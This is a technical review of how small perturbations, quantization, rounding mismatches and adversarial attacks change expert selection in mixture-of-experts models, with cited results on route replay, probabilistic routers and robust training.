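The same average can therefore result from very different numbers of flips. The values in the last column below are based on the assumption that no selection changes by more than one expert.

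| Experts selected (k) | Similarity after one swap | Selections changed at an average of 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 45% |

The share of selected experts that the noise replaced is more comparable. If every selection loses the same share, that share is (1 − J)/(1 + J) for any k, where J is the similarity. If the share varies between selections, applying the formula to the average similarity gives a minimum for the average share. A study should ideally report the flip rate as well, because when a fifth of the experts are replaced, a few tokens may have lost most of their experts or many may have lost one.

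### What the noise tests found

Li and Wicker report these average similarities for the ordinary top-k router and their full-covariance router, a probabilistic design explained below. DeepSeek-MoE runs 6 of 64 routed experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE runs 4 of 60.

| Model | Router | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite | Top-k | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.422 |
| Granite | Full-covariance | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.702 |
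| DeepSeek-MoE | Top-k | 0.956 | 0.712 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Full-covariance | 0.948 | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Top-k | 0.938 | 0.614 | 0.532 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Full-covariance | 0.956 | 0.672 | 0.612 |

At the lowest noise level, up to 24% of the top-k selections in Granite changed. At γ = 0.005, the noise replaced at least 21% of the selected experts in Granite, 17% in DeepSeek-MoE and 24% in Qwen1.5-MoE.

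These rates are high, but the noise is larger than γ suggests. γ sets the noise in each coordinate, and a Granite token has 1,536 coordinates, so the whole noise vector is about 39 times as long as the noise in a typical coordinate. If the levels in the table are values of γ, as the method description implies, the noise is about 4% as long as the token vector at γ = 0.001, 20% at 0.005 and 39% at 0.01. In DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, which have 2,048 coordinates, it is 45% at γ = 0.01. Li describes the noise as minimal and unrelated to meaning, but a token vector that has changed by 39% may no longer represent the same thing, and a good router might be right to pick other experts for it.

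The increase in replaced experts between γ = 0.002 and γ = 0.005 is also puzzling. In Granite, their estimated share rises from 4% to 21%, about fivefold, when the noise becomes 2.5 times as strong. If small margins were the only cause, we would expect a rise closer to proportional. Until the difference is explained, it would be unwise to use these results to estimate flip rates at other noise levels.

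The averages also cover only ten layers per model, which Li and Wicker chose because routing there was most sensitive. In Granite, Li had found the instability concentrated in the first two layers, the last four and two groups in between. The rates across a whole model are therefore probably lower.

### Do probabilistic routers flip less?

The Bayesian routers in Li's thesis, some of which the later paper calls variational routers, treat the scores or the selection as uncertain. In the full-covariance version, a small extra network predicts a correction to each token's scores, the uncertainty in each score, and how the uncertainties for different experts are related. The router then draws 35 sets of scores, converts each set into probabilities, averages them and runs the k experts with the highest averages. Another version learns a temperature for each token, divides the scores by it and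 samples k experts at random instead of taking the top k.

In the thesis, similarity on Granite was 0.650 for the ordinary router, 0.722 for sampling at a fixed temperature, and 0.822 to 0.897 for six Bayesian routers. The ordinary router's value matches the one at γ = 0.005 in the later paper, where the full-covariance router cut the estimated share of replaced experts in Granite from 21% to 6%.

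The improvement was much smaller on the other models. At the same noise level, the share fell from 17% to 14% in DeepSeek-MoE and from 24% to 20% in Qwen1.5-MoE. At γ = 0.001, the new router was slightly less stable than the old one in DeepSeek-MoE. Li and Wicker report an overall gain in routing stability of 38%, which matches the rise from 0.650 to 0.897 in the thesis. In the paper's own results, similarity at γ = 0.005 rose by 36% for Granite, 6% for DeepSeek-MoE and 9% for Qwen1.5-MoE. Li and Wicker tuned the method's settings on Granite and used them unchanged on the other models, which may explain part of the difference.

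The gain in similarity also depended on the choice of layers. At γ = 0.005, the full-covariance router raised similarity by 0.216 when it was used in Granite's ten most sensitive layers, 0.156 in the last ten, 0.098 in ten middle layers and only 0.018 in the first ten.

Testing any router that uses random numbers raises a further problem. If the clean and noisy runs draw different random numbers, the router may select different experts even for identical inputs, which lowers the similarity. If the runs share random numbers, those numbers can decide some selections in both runs and raise the similarity, even though the scores are as sensitive to the input as before. The descriptions of the tests do not specify whether the runs shared random numbers.

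This matters most for the learned-temperature router, which in the later paper samples from the scores of the original router, whose weights stay frozen. Its similarity on Granite at γ = 0.005 was nevertheless 0.840, against 0.650 for the original. Independent sampling should have made the selections less consistent, so shared random numbers seem a plausible explanation for at least part of the gain. The full-covariance router is less exposed to this problem because it averages 35 draws and can learn to move scores apart. A convincing test would compare the similarity under noise with the similarity between two runs on the same clean input, using fresh random numbers for each run.

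A router that picked the same eight experts for every input would have the maximum similarity of 1, so high similarity alone doesn't show that routing is good, either.

### Averages over tokens and layers

A perturbation can change which experts individual tokens use without changing each expert's average use. In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) built a face-recognition model that runs two of three experts for each image patch. To keep the router from neglecting any expert, they trained it with a load-balancing loss, a penalty computed from each expert's total use over a batch. This loss encourages each expert to process about two thirds of the patches, but it does not constrain which patches each expert processes.

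Suppose a third of the patches use experts A and B, a third use B and C, and a third use C and A. A perturbation moves the first group to B and C, the second to C and A, and the third to A and B. Each expert still processes two thirds of the patches, even though every patch has had one of its two experts replaced. Narayan and Patel also observe that certain experts tend to process certain parts of the face, such as the eyes and nose. That too is a tendency across many patches, so it could persist even if many individual patches changed experts.

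Averages over layers can instead mislead by making flips look rare. If 1% of selections flip in each of 48 layers, and flips in different layers are independent, about 38% of tokens have at least one flip (1 − 0.99⁴⁸). That share would be 1% if the same tokens flipped in every layer, and 48% if no token flipped more than once. Independence is unlikely in practice, because a flip in one layer changes the input to the next, and some tokens probably have small margins in many layers. Both effects would concentrate the flips on fewer tokens. The per-layer average is the same in all these cases, so it needs to be reported with the share of tokens that flip at least once.

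## What a changed expert selection costs

Small perturbations often change which experts run, but half of a model's selections could change and its answers could stay nearly the same. Most of the evidence on how much harm these changes do comes from quantization and from rounding differences between two software systems. Neither involves a changed input, but both let researchers run the same model with and without the changed selections.

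### How route replay works

A correlation between the number of changed expert selections and the loss of quality cannot show that the changes cause the loss. A stronger perturbation changes more selections, but it also distorts the attention layers and the experts' outputs. Quality would therefore fall as more selections changed, even if those changes were harmless.

Route replay controls the selections separately from everything else. For a quantized model, it works as follows:

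1. Run the quantized model on a fixed text and record which experts each layer selects for each token.
2. Run the original model on the same text, but override its routers with the recorded selections. All parameters stay at full precision.
3. Compare the resulting loss with the losses of the original and the quantized model. Any increase over the original came through the routing, because nothing else changed.

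The control for this experiment is to record the original model's own selections and replay them. The loss should then equal that of a normal run. If it doesn't, the replay code has a bug, such as giving a token the selection recorded for a neighbouring token.

The test can also run in reverse, by forcing the original model's selections on the quantized model and measuring how much of the added loss disappears. The two directions can give different results. Suppose the original has a loss of 2.00 and the quantized model 2.10. If the changed selections alone raise the original's loss to 2.02, routing accounts for 20% of the added loss. If restoring the original selections lowers the quantized model's loss to 2.05, routing accounts for 50%. Both estimates can be correct when the changed selections do more harm in a model whose experts are already distorted.

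If the experiment replays the router's scores as well as the selected set, it also changes the weights of experts that never flipped. The result then measures the harm from all changes in the router's output, not just flips.

To measure directly how much changes in expert selection reduce performance under attack or noise, one would record the experts selected for each patch of the clean image and force the same selections on the corresponding patches of the perturbed image.

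### Replaying the routes of a 4-bit model

Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, ran this test on OLMoE-1B-7B, which activates 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. They used 100 prompts in the style of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

Quantization to 4 bits changed an average of 0.53 of the eight experts selected for each token in each layer, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.54. Most affected selections lost one expert and a minority lost two, so roughly half of all selections changed. The vast majority of swaps were between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, and the top few ranks almost never changed. At 8 bits, the average was 0.22.

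The losses were as follows, where the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

| Parameters | Expert selections | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | Its own | 2.2767 |
| Full precision | Its own, replayed (control) | 2.2767 |
| Full precision | Recorded from the 4-bit model | 2.2790 |
| 4-bit | Its own | 2.3633 |

The control matched the original to all six printed decimals. Replaying the 4-bit model's selections raised the loss by 0.0023, 2.7% of the 0.0866 that full quantization added. The changed routes raised perplexity by about 0.2%, and full quantization raised it by about 9%.

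Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that the experts are substitutable, because the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts do nearly the same thing. That is plausible, but the jump also depends on the swapped expert's weight. OLMoE doesn't rescale its weights after selection, so an expert tied for eighth place has a weight of at most 1/9. The swap could therefore have little effect even if the two experts' outputs differ a lot, and the replay measures only the combined effect of the weight and the difference in outputs.

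In the same paper, the drift in expert selections (one minus the Jaccard similarity) had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in loss across 16 quantization settings. But the drift also had a correlation of 0.98 with a continuous measure of how far the router's probabilities had moved, and that measure predicted the loss about as well. The correlations alone therefore can't separate the effect of changed selections from that of a generally stronger disturbance.

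In some settings, drift and loss did not change in proportion. Quantizing only the first four layers caused 91% of the total increase in loss. Quantizing the other twelve raised the drift by a further 40% but the loss increase by only 9%. At 8 bits, Sakthivel and colleagues varied how many columns with extreme values stayed at 16 bits. The drift varied by less than 9% between these settings, while the increase in loss ranged from 0.003 to 0.054.

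They also tried to protect the routing by quantizing everything except the routers. At 4 bits this cut the drift by 20%, from 0.114 to 0.091, which suggests that most flips come from disturbed router inputs and only about a fifth from the router's own lower precision. But loss rose by 0.098 instead of 0.087. The same happened at 8 bits, with smaller changes. The paper doesn't explain the extra loss or give an uncertainty interval for it, so the result is only weak evidence that protecting routers is harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer flips mean a better model.

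The models with the most flips did not lose the most quality either. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B swapped 0.80 of its eight selected experts, and its loss rose by 0.058, less than OLMoE's did. DeepSeek-V2-Lite swapped 0.47 of its six, and its loss rose by 0.025, though the quantization software left its routers at 16 bits, which may have helped.

The replay covers only one model, one quantizer and one set of prompts, which is its main limit. The 2.7% also has no confidence interval. The paper reports the loss over 119,952 token positions, but that number is exactly 16 × 7,497, so it may count each token once per layer. In that case the text had only about 7,500 tokens.

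### Larger estimates from other tests

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports a higher figure for OLMoE and Qwen3. At 4 bits, restoring the original router scores in the compressed model removed 7 to 15% of the changes in its top choice for the next token. The test used 64 sequences for each model and type of text, and nine kinds of compression or noise, none of which changed the router's own parameters.

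This is a share of changed decisions. The paper doesn't report a share of the loss or of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But it finds that the number of changed decisions grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. If that rule also applies to the model with restored scores, 7 to 15% fewer changed decisions corresponds to a KL divergence about 14 to 28% lower. The gap between this result and the 2.7% is therefore probably wider than the difference between the raw percentages.

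The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Quantization makes the correct token less likely at some positions and more likely at others. These changes partly cancel in the average loss, but not in the KL divergence or in a count of changed decisions, which count every departure from the original model. Changed routes could thus alter many predictions while raising the average loss only slightly. The two experiments also ran in opposite directions, and the one on changed decisions restored the scores as well as the selections.

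Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *EAC-MoE*, ran the swap in both directions at 3 bits, on text from Wikipedia, and their results are the strongest evidence that changed routing is costly. They report perplexity:

| Parameters | Router scores | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | Full precision | 3.84 | 6.51 |
| Full precision | 3-bit | 4.17 | 6.76 |
| 3-bit | Full precision | 4.21 | 6.81 |
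| 3-bit | 3-bit | 4.65 | 7.17 |

Taking logarithms of these figures makes them comparable with the losses above. Using the 3-bit model's routing in the original model reproduces 43% of the increase in loss for Mixtral and 39% for DeepSeek-MoE. Restoring the original routing in the 3-bit model removes 52% of the increase for Mixtral and 53% for DeepSeek-MoE.

These shares are about 15 to 20 times OLMoE's. For Mixtral, part of the difference may be because it runs only two experts, so a flip replaces one that can have nearly half the weight. This doesn't explain DeepSeek-MoE's share, because that model runs 6 of 64 experts and so divides them as finely as OLMoE does. Its total increase in loss was also similar to OLMoE's, at 0.097.

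The method may explain more. Chen and colleagues replayed the scores, so their figures include every shift in the experts' weights. They describe no control in which a model replays its own scores, so an error in the replay code would have looked like routing damage in both directions. The quantizer in this test also seems cruder than the one in their main experiments, where Mixtral reached a perplexity of 4.16 at about 3 bits. Replaying only the selections on DeepSeek-MoE, with that control, would show how much of the 39% comes from changed selections.

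Quantization did not send many tokens to arbitrary experts in any of these tests. Even when Chen and colleagues quantized DeepSeek-MoE to 2 bits, 95.9% of the experts that dropped out of the selection still ranked in the top 16 of 64. The random replacements described earlier are therefore weak evidence of how much a flip between two experts with nearly equal scores harms performance.

### Why smaller perturbations may give routing a larger share

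In the test that restored the router scores, routing accounted for a much larger share of the changed decisions at 8 bits than at 4. There is a simple reason to expect a difference in this direction, apart from the exact ties mentioned earlier.

Let ε be the size of the perturbation. The smooth part of the change in output is proportional to ε, so its square is proportional to ε². A flip causes a jump whose size hardly depends on ε, but the chance of a flip is roughly proportional to ε when the perturbation is small compared with typical routing margins. The average squared jump is therefore roughly proportional to ε, so as ε decreases it shrinks more slowly than the square of the smooth part.

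Suppose flips account for 3% of the average squared change at some perturbation size. With a perturbation ten times smaller, the flip part falls tenfold and the smooth part a hundredfold, so the flips' share rises to about 24%. At a hundredth of the original size, their share is about 76%, though the total change is far smaller.

If this is right, routing should matter most, in relative terms, for tiny perturbations such as rounding errors, and less for perturbations large enough to hurt the model by themselves. The 3-bit results of Chen and colleagues don't fit this pattern, unless the shifts in expert weights explain them. The argument also assumes that the perturbation has no preferred direction, which isn't true of an attacker's perturbation.

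### Do quantizers that preserve routing work better?

Several quantization methods are designed to preserve the original expert selections, and the researchers who developed them treat changed selections as a major cause of damage. The methods' results are useful here to the extent that the improved model differs from its baseline only in routing.

*EAQuant* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that. One part of its method adjusts how the router's weights are quantized, so that the router's scores and probabilities stay near the original ones. With 3-bit weights and 4-bit activations (the values that pass between layers), adding only this part to DuQuant, an existing quantizer, raised average accuracy on five tasks from 63.3% to 64.2% for OLMoE and from 62.8% to 63.2% for DeepSeek-MoE.

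These small gains are also uneven. About three quarters of the improvement on OLMoE came from one task, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Perplexity fell only from 10.77 to 10.71, compared with 7.49 for the original model. Fu and colleagues also tested a way of smoothing extreme activation values, which raised OLMoE's accuracy by 2.1 points. Adding the routing adjustment to the smoothing raised accuracy by only another 0.07 points for OLMoE and 0.14 for DeepSeek-MoE. So reducing the disturbance in general achieves most of what the routing adjustment achieves by itself.

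Their results contradict the finding that more precise routers make a quantized model worse. When they raised the precision of OLMoE's routers from 3-bit weights and 4-bit activations to 8 bits for both, perplexity fell from 11.09 to 10.77. This removed only about 7% of the loss that quantization had added.

Chen and colleagues' router calibration brings larger gains. Their method keeps the routers at full precision and retrains them layer by layer to match the original model's scores for the highest-ranked experts, despite the distorted inputs. The baseline is GPTQ, a standard quantization method, at the same number of bits. The table shows the share of the added loss that calibration removed, calculated from the paper's perplexities.

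| Model | About 3 bits | About 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 13% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 40% | 56% |

For Mixtral at 3 bits, accuracy on eight tasks also rose by 3.3 points, even though perplexity hardly changed. A better router can therefore repair a good part of the damage in some models. How much of that damage came from flips is still unclear, because calibration also improves the weights of all the selected experts and fits parameters to the quantized model's distorted inputs, whereas GPTQ leaves the routers unchanged. The calibration text also came from the same collection as the perplexity test text.

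*Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that penalizes changes in the router scores, the ranking of the selected experts and the margin at the cutoff. On Solar-Open-100B at 4 bits, perplexity was 6.81 with this method and 7.12 with the baseline, compared with 6.06 for the original model. Agreement between the original and quantized models' expert selections improved by 11% in the layer with the largest gain.

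However, the penalty influences how the method rounds the weights throughout each block, including those that feed the router. Rounding that preserves the router's scores probably also preserves its input, which the experts share. The model may be better because its experts receive less distorted inputs, with fewer flips as a by-product. On Solar-Open with quantized weights, one variant without the ranking and margin terms reached a lower perplexity (6.72) than the full method, though the full method did better in the two other settings.

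Park and colleagues point out that small routing errors can accumulate when a model writes a long answer, because each changed token becomes part of the input for the next. In a format that also quantizes activations, their method raised Solar-Open's score on tasks with generated reasoning from 61.8 to 64.4, but raised its score on multiple-choice tasks by only 0.04 points. Replay tests can't measure this accumulation because they use a fixed text. Errors in the weights also accumulate, though, so it is unclear whether routing accounts for a larger share of the damage in long answers than in short ones.

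### When rounding errors disrupt training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. For speed, most systems use one piece of software to generate the answers and another to train. Both use the same parameters, but their rounding errors differ enough to change which experts the router selects when its scores for them are nearly tied.

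Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, then processed the same text with the training software. About 10% of the expert selections differed between the two runs, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one of the model's 48 layers. If the differences had been independent, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one, so they were somewhat concentrated on certain tokens.

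The changed probabilities matter because of how the training algorithm weights each token. It multiplies the token's update by the ratio

w = (probability under the current parameters) / (probability under the parameters that generated the answer)

and limits the effect of ratios far from 1. This is valid only if the probability in the denominator is the one with which the token was really generated. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.30, and a flip lowers it to 0.15 in the training software. The training data then contain this token twice as often as the training software's version of the model would produce it. If the training software computes both parts of the ratio, w is 1 before the first update, and nothing corrects the excess. If the denominator comes from the generating software, w is 0.5 although no parameter has changed. The algorithm then treats the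 difference as the result of learning, and may ignore the token because the ratio is outside the allowed range.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records the experts selected during generation and forces the training software to use them. The training software still weights those experts by its own scores, so the router continues to learn. On the mathematics answers, replay cut the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities from 0.00154 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one, and replay reduced their number by around nine tenths.

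This is good evidence that top-k routing can amplify a tiny disturbance. The replay changed only the selections, and a mistake in its code would most likely have increased the divergence. Replay removed about half the divergence, which also fits the expectation that flips matter most when the perturbation is very small. But the average divergence was tiny with or without replay, and nothing in the comparison indicates that either version of the model gave worse answers. A user of the finished model sees only one version's output. The rare tokens whose probability doubles or halves are the relevant finding for robustness to changed inputs, since an attacker could look for inputs where that happens.

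In training, by contrast, a small mismatch can compound over many updates. Ma and colleagues report that a run with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question, collapsed at step 120. Its best average score on four mathematics tests was 48.8. They found that route replay prevented such collapses and slowed training by only about 3%. But GSPO, an algorithm that computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, completed the same training without replay or a collapse and reached 66.8. Flips may well have helped to cause the collapse, but preventing them is not the only way to avoid it.

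*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares replay with other remedies on the same Qwen3 model. Truncated importance sampling leaves the routing unchanged and weights each token's update by the ratio of the training software's probability to the generating software's, capped at 2. The paper's own method adds a filter that drops the 8% of answers whose expert use differs most between the two systems. The table gives the average of the best accuracies on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

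| Training setup | GRPO | With route replay | With truncated importance sampling | With sampling correction and filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One update per batch of answers | 71% | 70% | 76% | 75% |
| Sixteen updates per batch | 47% | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Generation and training in parallel | 57% | 61% | 60% | 65% |

In the parallel setup, uncorrected GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps, with its reward becoming negative and its answers shrinking from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Replay prevented the collapse, but accuracy still declined late in training. Replay helped most when the answers came from older parameters, and did not improve accuracy when each batch was used for only one update. With sixteen updates per batch, the correction that ignores routing did much better than replay. Ma and colleagues instead found that replay did better than the same correction. The setups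 differ in several ways. For example, Jin and colleagues generated answers at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit, so their mismatch was larger than rounding alone would cause.

The filter's success is hard to attribute to routing because none of the compared methods dropped 8% of the answers by another criterion, such as the mismatch in token probabilities. The filter also compares each expert's total use over an answer, so it can miss changes in expert selection that cancel out across tokens.

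The two groups also disagree about what replay does to the gradients. An expert that doesn't run for a token receives no direct gradient from it, so replay sends the training signal to the experts that helped to generate the answer. Ma and colleagues regard this as an advantage. Jin and colleagues call it a bias, because the experts that the current router would choose instead learn nothing from that token. They give the example of two experts with identical outputs for an input. Swapping them doesn't change the deployed model's token probabilities, but during training it determines which of the two learns.

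## Attacking the router, and whether standard attacks miss the weakness

Quantization and rounding disturb a model at random, but an attacker can aim for the routing boundary. PGD does not aim for it, because the gradient it follows describes only the current routing region. A model can therefore pass a PGD test even when a dangerous boundary is close by, and its measured robustness will be too high.

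### What the gradient leaves out

PGD's gradient leaves out the selection, just as the training gradient does. For one coordinate of the layer's output, it is

∇f(x) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(x) ∇Eᵢ(x) + Σᵢ Eᵢ(x) ∇Gᵢ(x),

with both sums over the selected experts only. The first sum tells an attacker how to disturb the experts that are running, and the second how to shift weight among them. Neither shows whether an unselected expert would misclassify the input.

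Suppose an attacker can change a number x from 0 to any value between −1 and 1, and a two-class model makes an error when its loss exceeds 0.69. The loss is 0.3 + 0.2x to the right of a routing boundary at x = −0.1, and 1.5 to the left of it. The gradient at 0 is positive, so PGD moves right and stops at x = 1, where the loss is only 0.5, and the model counts as robust. Moving x just over 0.1 to the left would have caused an error.

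Starting PGD from random points would solve the problem here, because 45% of them lie beyond the boundary. Random starts help much less with images. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. If the router scores respond linearly and equally strongly to all of them, a random start typically moves the image only 1/96 as far towards a given boundary as the best perturbation of the same maximum size. PGD may still cross a boundary by accident because its steps are finite, but the next gradient is then calculated in the new region and may lead straight back.

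Gradient masking is when a model resists gradient-based attacks only because its gradients are uninformative. Puigcerver and colleagues tested vision models with PGD and a variant called AutoPGD, both of which are gradient-based, so their results could also reflect gradient masking.

### A discontinuous layer that seemed robust

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) introduced jumps on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They replaced the usual ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. When values i and j tie at the threshold, the input to the next layer jumps by v · (Wᵢ − Wⱼ), where v is the tied value and Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the next layer's weight columns for the two positions. The jump in a top-k router has the same form, with the gate weight in place of v and the experts' outputs in place of the weight columns.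 Xiao and colleagues wanted the jumps to be so dense that an attacker's gradients would be useless.

Their tests seemed to confirm the idea, both with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs that an attack has just perturbed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked the released defence with a method designed for it, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and the defence keeps a tenth of the values.

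| Training | Activation | Clean | Strongest original attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find successful perturbations only by chance. When they plotted the loss close to clean images, it stayed roughly constant over a tiny distance, jumped, and stayed constant again, so the gradient on one plateau could not be used to predict the loss on the next.

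Their successful attack estimated the slope over a wider area, from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. The printed formula averages the gradients at those points, but the text describes an attack that uses differences in loss. For a discontinuous model the two are not equivalent. An average of gradients still omits the jumps, while a difference between two losses includes any jump that lies between the two points. An estimate of the second kind is

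ĝ = average over δ of [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ / (2σ²),

where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the one-dimensional example, the losses at 0.5 and −0.5 are 0.4 and 1.5, so this attack moves left and finds the error.

The adversarially trained network scored 0.16%, against 43.6% for its ReLU counterpart in the original tests. The jumps may have reduced robustness, as Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations may create new adversarial examples. The training method could also explain the result, because adversarial training only protects against perturbations that the attack used in training can find. If that attack fails, the model trains on examples that are too easy. The same training problem applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose designers commonly train them on PGD examples.

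K-winners-take-all is only partly comparable to top-k routing, mainly because its jumps are much denser. A convolutional layer with 64 channels at a resolution of 32 × 32 has 65,536 output values. Keeping a tenth of them leaves about 387 million pairs of a kept and a dropped value that could swap, compared with 448 pairs for a router that picks 8 of 64 experts. A single router that sends a whole image to one of four experts has only three. Within each of that router's regions, PGD gets a good gradient and can attack the current expert in the usual way. It should therefore miss errors beyond the region's boundary, but not fail altogether as it did on k-winners-take-all.

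### What a sound test includes

The remedies for gradient masking are well known, and most of them carry over to routers:

- An attack that uses only the model's outputs, such as random search or the difference estimate above, can detect a jump. Its weakness is cost, since it needs many more runs of the model.
- A soft surrogate runs the real top-k model forwards but computes the gradient as if every expert had received some softmax weight. The gradient then includes the unselected experts. A high temperature makes the surrogate unlike the real model, and a low one makes the gradient vanish away from the boundary, so it is sensible to try several.
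- A loss on the router scores can aim at the boundary directly. To replace expert i with expert j, the attacker adds a multiple of zⱼ − zᵢ to the usual loss. The scores have useful gradients even though the selection does not. After the switch, PGD can continue in the new region. With four experts and k = 1, this takes three runs per input. With two experts in each of 12 layers there are already 4,096 routes, too many to try them all.
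- Perturbations can also come from another model, ideally a soft-routed copy of the one under test. Tramèr and colleagues warn that transfer is a weak test unless the two models are very similar, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

An input should count as robust only if all these attacks fail on it. Comparing their results can also show when the attack on the whole model is too weak. That attack may use any perturbation within the limit, including one designed against a single component, so if the component attack does more damage, the attack on the whole model has failed to find the worst case.

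### A jump or a weak expert?

A successful attack on the router doesn't show that the discontinuity caused the failure. The attack may have sent the input to an expert that handles it badly, which could also happen with a continuous router.

Suppose an attack changes the scores of two experts until the weaker one leads by 5. A top-1 router then gives that expert all the weight and a softmax router gives it 99.3%, so softmax offers almost no protection. If the lead is only 0.1, the top-1 router still gives the weaker expert all the weight, but the softmax router gives it 52%, so the better expert contributes nearly half of the output. The abrupt switch in top-1 routing therefore matters mainly when the lead is small.

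Two tests could separate these causes. The first is route replay, which runs the perturbed image through the experts selected for the clean image and would show whether the error came through the routing. The second keeps the perturbed image's router scores but blends the experts by softmax instead of selecting the top k. If the error persists, continuous routing would not have prevented it. Sending clean images to the experts that the attack selects would also help, because it measures how weak those experts are without perturbation. None of the three studies below reports all of these tests, so their evidence on the cause is indirect.

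### Steady routers with vulnerable experts

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, built image classifiers in which a router picks one of two experts in each layer. Each expert is a fixed half of the layer's channels, and an image's route is the sequence of experts picked for it across all layers. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 0%.

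They then trained only the routers adversarially and left the experts unchanged. This raised accuracy under PGD to 37.64%. A dense model the size of a single route reached 47.68% when all its parameters were adversarially trained.

To find out why steadier routers were not enough, Zhang, Cai and colleagues sorted 10,000 attacked images by whether the router's selection changed in any layer and whether the final prediction was wrong. They report that the route stayed the same for 76.27% of images, and that 31.74% of all images had both an unchanged route and a correct prediction. The other cells below follow from these figures and the overall accuracy of 37.64%.

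| Expert selections | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same in every layer | 31.74% | 44.53% |
| Changed in at least one layer | 5.90% | 17.83% |

For about 71% of the wrong predictions, the model used exactly the same experts as on the clean image, so switching experts cannot have caused them. Predictions were wrong for 75% of the images whose route changed and 58% of those whose route did not. If the error rate had been 58% for the rerouted images too, the overall error rate would have fallen by only about 4 percentage points. Even that difference may not be due to routing, because images that are easy to reroute may also be easy to misclassify.

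These figures describe the errors that PGD found in a model with hardened routers. An attack with a loss on the router scores might have changed more routes and so caused more errors.

When Zhang, Cai and colleagues went on to train the experts adversarially too, predictions became more robust but the routers became less steady. They concluded that ordinary adversarial training fails because the routers and experts do not adapt to each other. Their method, AdvMoE, treats this as a problem with two levels. For expert parameters ψ and router parameters φ, it solves

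minimise over ψ: L(ψ, φ*(ψ)), where φ*(ψ) minimises L(ψ, φ) over φ.

The loss L combines the error on clean images with the change in prediction under attack. In practice, the method alternates between updating the routers on one batch of images with the experts fixed and updating the experts on another batch with the routers fixed. It runs a new PGD attack for each update.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. Their CIFAR-10 results below are for models based on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The last column is the robustness gap under AutoAttack in percentage points.

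| Adversarially trained model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, full width | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% | 38.3 |
| Dense, half width | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% | 37.9 |
| Mixture of experts, ordinary method | 78.84% | 45.57% | 40.42% | 38.4 |
| Mixture of experts, AdvMoE | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% | 35.0 |

AdvMoE still selects one expert per layer, so its routing is as discontinuous as before. Hard selection therefore didn't make the ordinary method's poor result unavoidable. AdvMoE needs about twice the computation in training, but extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the ordinary method's accuracy under PGD rose only to 46.79% when it used 10 attack steps per update instead of 2.

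AdvMoE's advantage over the full-width dense model is less certain. It shrinks from 1.7 points under PGD to 0.4 under AutoAttack, and from 4.0 to 0.8 for a wider network. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the ResNet-18 version of AdvMoE was less robust than the dense model under PGD, at 43.32% against 44.64%. The method also worked less well with ten experts per layer, which the paper attributes to routers being harder to make robust when there are many possible routes.

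### When an attack on the experts beats an attack on the whole model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the router and the experts separately in models that send each whole image to one of four complete networks. The router attack searches for a perturbation that changes the routing while the experts receive the clean image. The expert attack searches for one that changes the experts' outputs while the router receives the clean image. After the search, both attacks are tested by giving the perturbed image to the router and the experts alike.

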